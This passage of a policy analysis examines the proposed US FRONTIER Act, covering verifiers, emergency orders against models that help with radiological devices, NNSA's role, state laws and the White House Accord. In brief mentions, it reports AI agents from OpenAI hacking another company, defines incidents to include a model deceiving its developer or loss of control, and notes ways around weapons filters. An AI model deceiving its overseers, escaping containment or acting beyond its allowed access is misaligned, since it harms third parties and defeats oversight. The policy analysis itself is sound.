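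The verifier has the broader job of judging whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. It can see unredacted records, question staff and examine models that the company uses only internally. When it recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to say what it will do. The verifier then has a week to say whether that is adequate.

The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for blocking access, failing to report or misleading officials, but it sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, so a company that openly refused to fix a problem might pay nothing. Bullock found the same weakness in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, and wanted clear enforcement power. The FRONTIER Act added that power for emergencies, but not for serious problems that aren't urgent.

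### From a dangerous answer to a court

Suppose a very large developer sells access to a model that it runs on its own computers. A tester finds that the model gives useful, unpublished help with a radiological device. What happens next depends on who employs the tester.

If the tester works for the developer, the developer does not have to report the discovery within 72 hours. That deadline applies to a "critical safety incident", which means tampering with or theft of the weights, actual harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater danger. A dangerous ability that nobody has yet used does not qualify. The developer would still have to follow its own plan, and the verifier might find the result in the developer's records.

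If the tester works for the verifier, a different 72-hour rule applies. Once the verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has three days to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The clock starts with that determination, so the verifier could spend weeks confirming the result first. If the Secretary then acts two days after the referral, the case could run like this:

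| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier determines that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | Deadline for the referral |
| 5 | The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 8 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 15 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 45 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after that hearing |
| 48 | The Secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would expire |
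| 49 | The company sues in the federal district court in Washington, DC |
| 59 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 138 | The final order expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. An order could restrict only part of what the model does, for example by forbidding answers about radioactive sources until the company installed a better filter. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

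The word "imminent" could decide the case, since the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable danger, the Secretary could argue that the model's ability is enough to make the risk imminent. The company would probably answer that the risk is imminent only if someone is planning an attack. The Secretary's reading is more useful because a verifier will rarely know about a plot, but Congress should write it into the definition.

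At the hearing, the Secretary has to prove that adequate evidence supports the order and show the company everything he relied on. This is fair to the company but awkward in a nuclear case, where the best evidence might be a classified NNSA assessment that most of the company's staff could not legally read. The bill allows a classified annex for Congress but has no similar provision for classified evidence at the hearing. The Secretary might have to leave out his strongest evidence or rely on the company having a lawyer with the right clearance.

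Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on a constitutional claim. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered the facts. The judge could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

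These protections are much better than those Anthropic had against the unpublished order of June 2026, but they do not help if the Secretary ignores a referral, because the bill gives him no deadline to respond.

### What would be left for NNSA?

The bill does not mention the Energy Department or NNSA. Before issuing an order, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult only the new under secretary for AI security, whom he would appoint without Senate confirmation.

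The Secretary's order would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground. This would stop a future administration from using export controls the way they were used against Anthropic in June, and give companies a single set of rules.

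But if NNSA found that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon and Commerce disagreed, the Energy Secretary could not use his own powers over nuclear technology. The president could still tell the Commerce Secretary to act, and dismiss a secretary who refused. The bill's restriction covers only imminent risks, so the government would have more legal options if the risk were not imminent.

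NNSA could keep testing models by agreement with developers, who would not have to publish a risk report before lending it a model for evaluation. NNSA's experts might also advise Commerce on which verifiers to license, since the bill allows expert panels on particular risks. A verifier could hire a national laboratory as a subcontractor, but the laboratory would have to meet conflict-of-interest and confidentiality rules designed for private firms.

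A short amendment would give NNSA a proper role by requiring Commerce to send it every nuclear or radiological referral immediately and giving NNSA a few days to reply in writing. If the Secretary rejected NNSA's advice, he would have to explain why to Congress. Under the current bill, emergency orders go only to the commerce and judiciary committees. They should also go to the Armed Services committees, which oversee NNSA.

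### State laws and the White House Accord

Developers already have some similar duties under state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has passed a law that also requires outside audits. Bullock notes that the June draft copied some of California's provisions almost word for word.

A publication rule such as California's SB 53 can achieve little by itself. According to Bullock, xAI complies by publishing a plan that describes its safeguards only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. New York gave its financial regulator some power to write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state agency could supervise AI companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

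The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to supervise the work.

The companies first set deadlines on December 3. They agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

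| | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None yet; a bill | California law | New York law | None; voluntary |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Not required | Not required | Auditor chosen by the company |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
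| Can officials suspend a model by emergency order? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Names nuclear weapons as a risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows the accord's main weakness here. The accord calls for companies to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and sets no common testing method. An auditor could therefore meet all its terms without considering nuclear risk. Amazon did not sign, despite its own radiological findings. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

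But the accord is much faster than a statute. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due around the end of August. Even if Commerce licensed the first verifier that day, companies would have until August 2028 to hire one. The accord's auditors could use that time to find out which tests work, and NNSA could offer them an unclassified set of nuclear-risk tests now.

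### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the restriction on states targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

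The ban in the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but it is narrower than the one in the June draft, which would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan so far but thought it would do more harm than good, because its ban could reach child-safety laws and stop states from responding to new dangers. A group of 203 state lawmakers also opposed the draft's ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill died after the White House objected to it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying at a December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

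Industry groups want a single national rule. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state laws could drive smaller businesses out of some states. That argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for this bill, because few small businesses train models above the threshold.

Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would cover more incidents and add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. In a November 19 outline, she also proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. She had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).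 The original bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends.

A national standard makes sense for nuclear risk because state officials generally cannot see weapons secrets and have no equivalent of NNSA. But the July text would ban state rules immediately, while giving companies a year to publish their federal safety plans and Commerce six months to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For part of that time, neither a state nor the federal government could enforce a duty that California enforces today.

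Trahan's change would close the gap, but lawyers would then argue about which law protects people better. One law might require a report within 72 hours but cover only a few types of incident, while another might allow 15 days but cover many more. Congress could name an official to decide, or let the states keep their rules until the federal ones are working.

### Can the verifiers do the job?

The most basic objection is that the bill never sets a measurable standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to its users, and raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion radiological attack by one percentage point. The expected damage is:

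0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million per year

The benefits are 50 times larger, so the model passes, even if the developer could remove the dangerous ability for $1 million. The NRC's standard of adequate protection does not allow this trade-off. A better test for AI would compare the risk from a particular ability with the cost of removing it, because the rest of the model's benefits would remain.

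Verifiers would also propose their own tests, subject to Commerce's approval, so two verifiers might reach different conclusions about the same model. Supporters can reasonably reply that the science is too new for a fixed method. The bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's methods become obsolete. Commerce could still set a minimum list of nuclear and radiological tests and let verifiers add to it.

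Another objection is that the companies choose and pay the people who check them. Bullock predicts that auditors under the Illinois law will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act has stronger safeguards against this than the Illinois law. Annual auditors can't own a stake in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. Verifiers must show they are independent of the AI industry, and can lose their licence if a model they approved proves unsafe and they failed to flag the problem.

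These rules still allow a developer to replace a strict verifier with a more relaxed one. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, so their main reason to be strict would be the threat of losing their licence. Commerce could instead assign each developer a verifier from a list and charge the developer for it. Reactor owners similarly pay for NRC inspections and can't choose the inspectors.

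The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix. The bill does not require verifiers to employ people with the clearances needed to judge answers about weapon design, and few private firms are likely to have many such employees. Radiological risks are easier to assess without classified information, so private verifiers could start with those and leave weapon design to NNSA.

The government also needs staff to read the reports. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the July bill authorises no money for the new under secretary's office. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

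Some risks appear before a company releases a model. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, then pushed for the bill to include language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). An unreleased model could also create nuclear risk if a thief copied it or an employee misused it.

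The bill provides fairly good continuing oversight of the largest companies, because their verifiers must examine internal models and the Secretary can suspend a model's development. It provides much less oversight of smaller companies. A developer in the lowest tier could publish its first risk report on the same day it releases the model's weights, when it would be too late to act on the report.

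### Lessons from reactor inspection

Several features of reactor inspection would work well for AI. Verifiers with continuing access could notice gradual changes, as resident inspectors do at reactors. They would also have an advantage over reactor inspectors, who learn little about one pump by testing the pump next to it. Because every copy of a model is the same, verifiers could put thousands of questions to one copy and apply the results to all the others until the developer updates the model.

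A graded response like the NRC's would also be useful. Commerce could order extra assessments, but it has no clear power to require a repair unless the risk is imminent. Congress could let the department set a deadline for fixing any serious weakness that a verifier finds, with a daily fine for missing it.

Three Mile Island showed that a regulator should pass on a warning from one plant to the others, but the FRONTIER Act would not require Commerce to do this for AI developers. Commerce would collect incident reports and send Congress an anonymous summary once a year, starting in January 2028. If one company discovered a way around the filters that block weapons questions, its rivals might not hear about it for months. Commerce should have to send other developers a confidential warning within days.

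Reactor workers can also talk to an inspector without telling their manager. The June draft protected AI employees who reported a violation of federal law, though Bullock wanted it to also cover reports of serious dangers that are legal. The July bill does not protect whistleblowers.

A regulator could order an AI model shut down, as the NRC can with a reactor, but it would be harder to make sure the model stayed off. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain a way to do this, according to WLRN. The NRC can be sure that a closed reactor stays closed because it is too big to move and inspectors can visit it.

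Nobody can do the same with published weights. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them break it. It would not normally bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model, and officials might never learn that they had it. The order could still stop the developer from distributing more copies or releasing an improved version. But if the model gave useful help with a radiological device, the remaining protection would be the locks and guards around the radioactive material.
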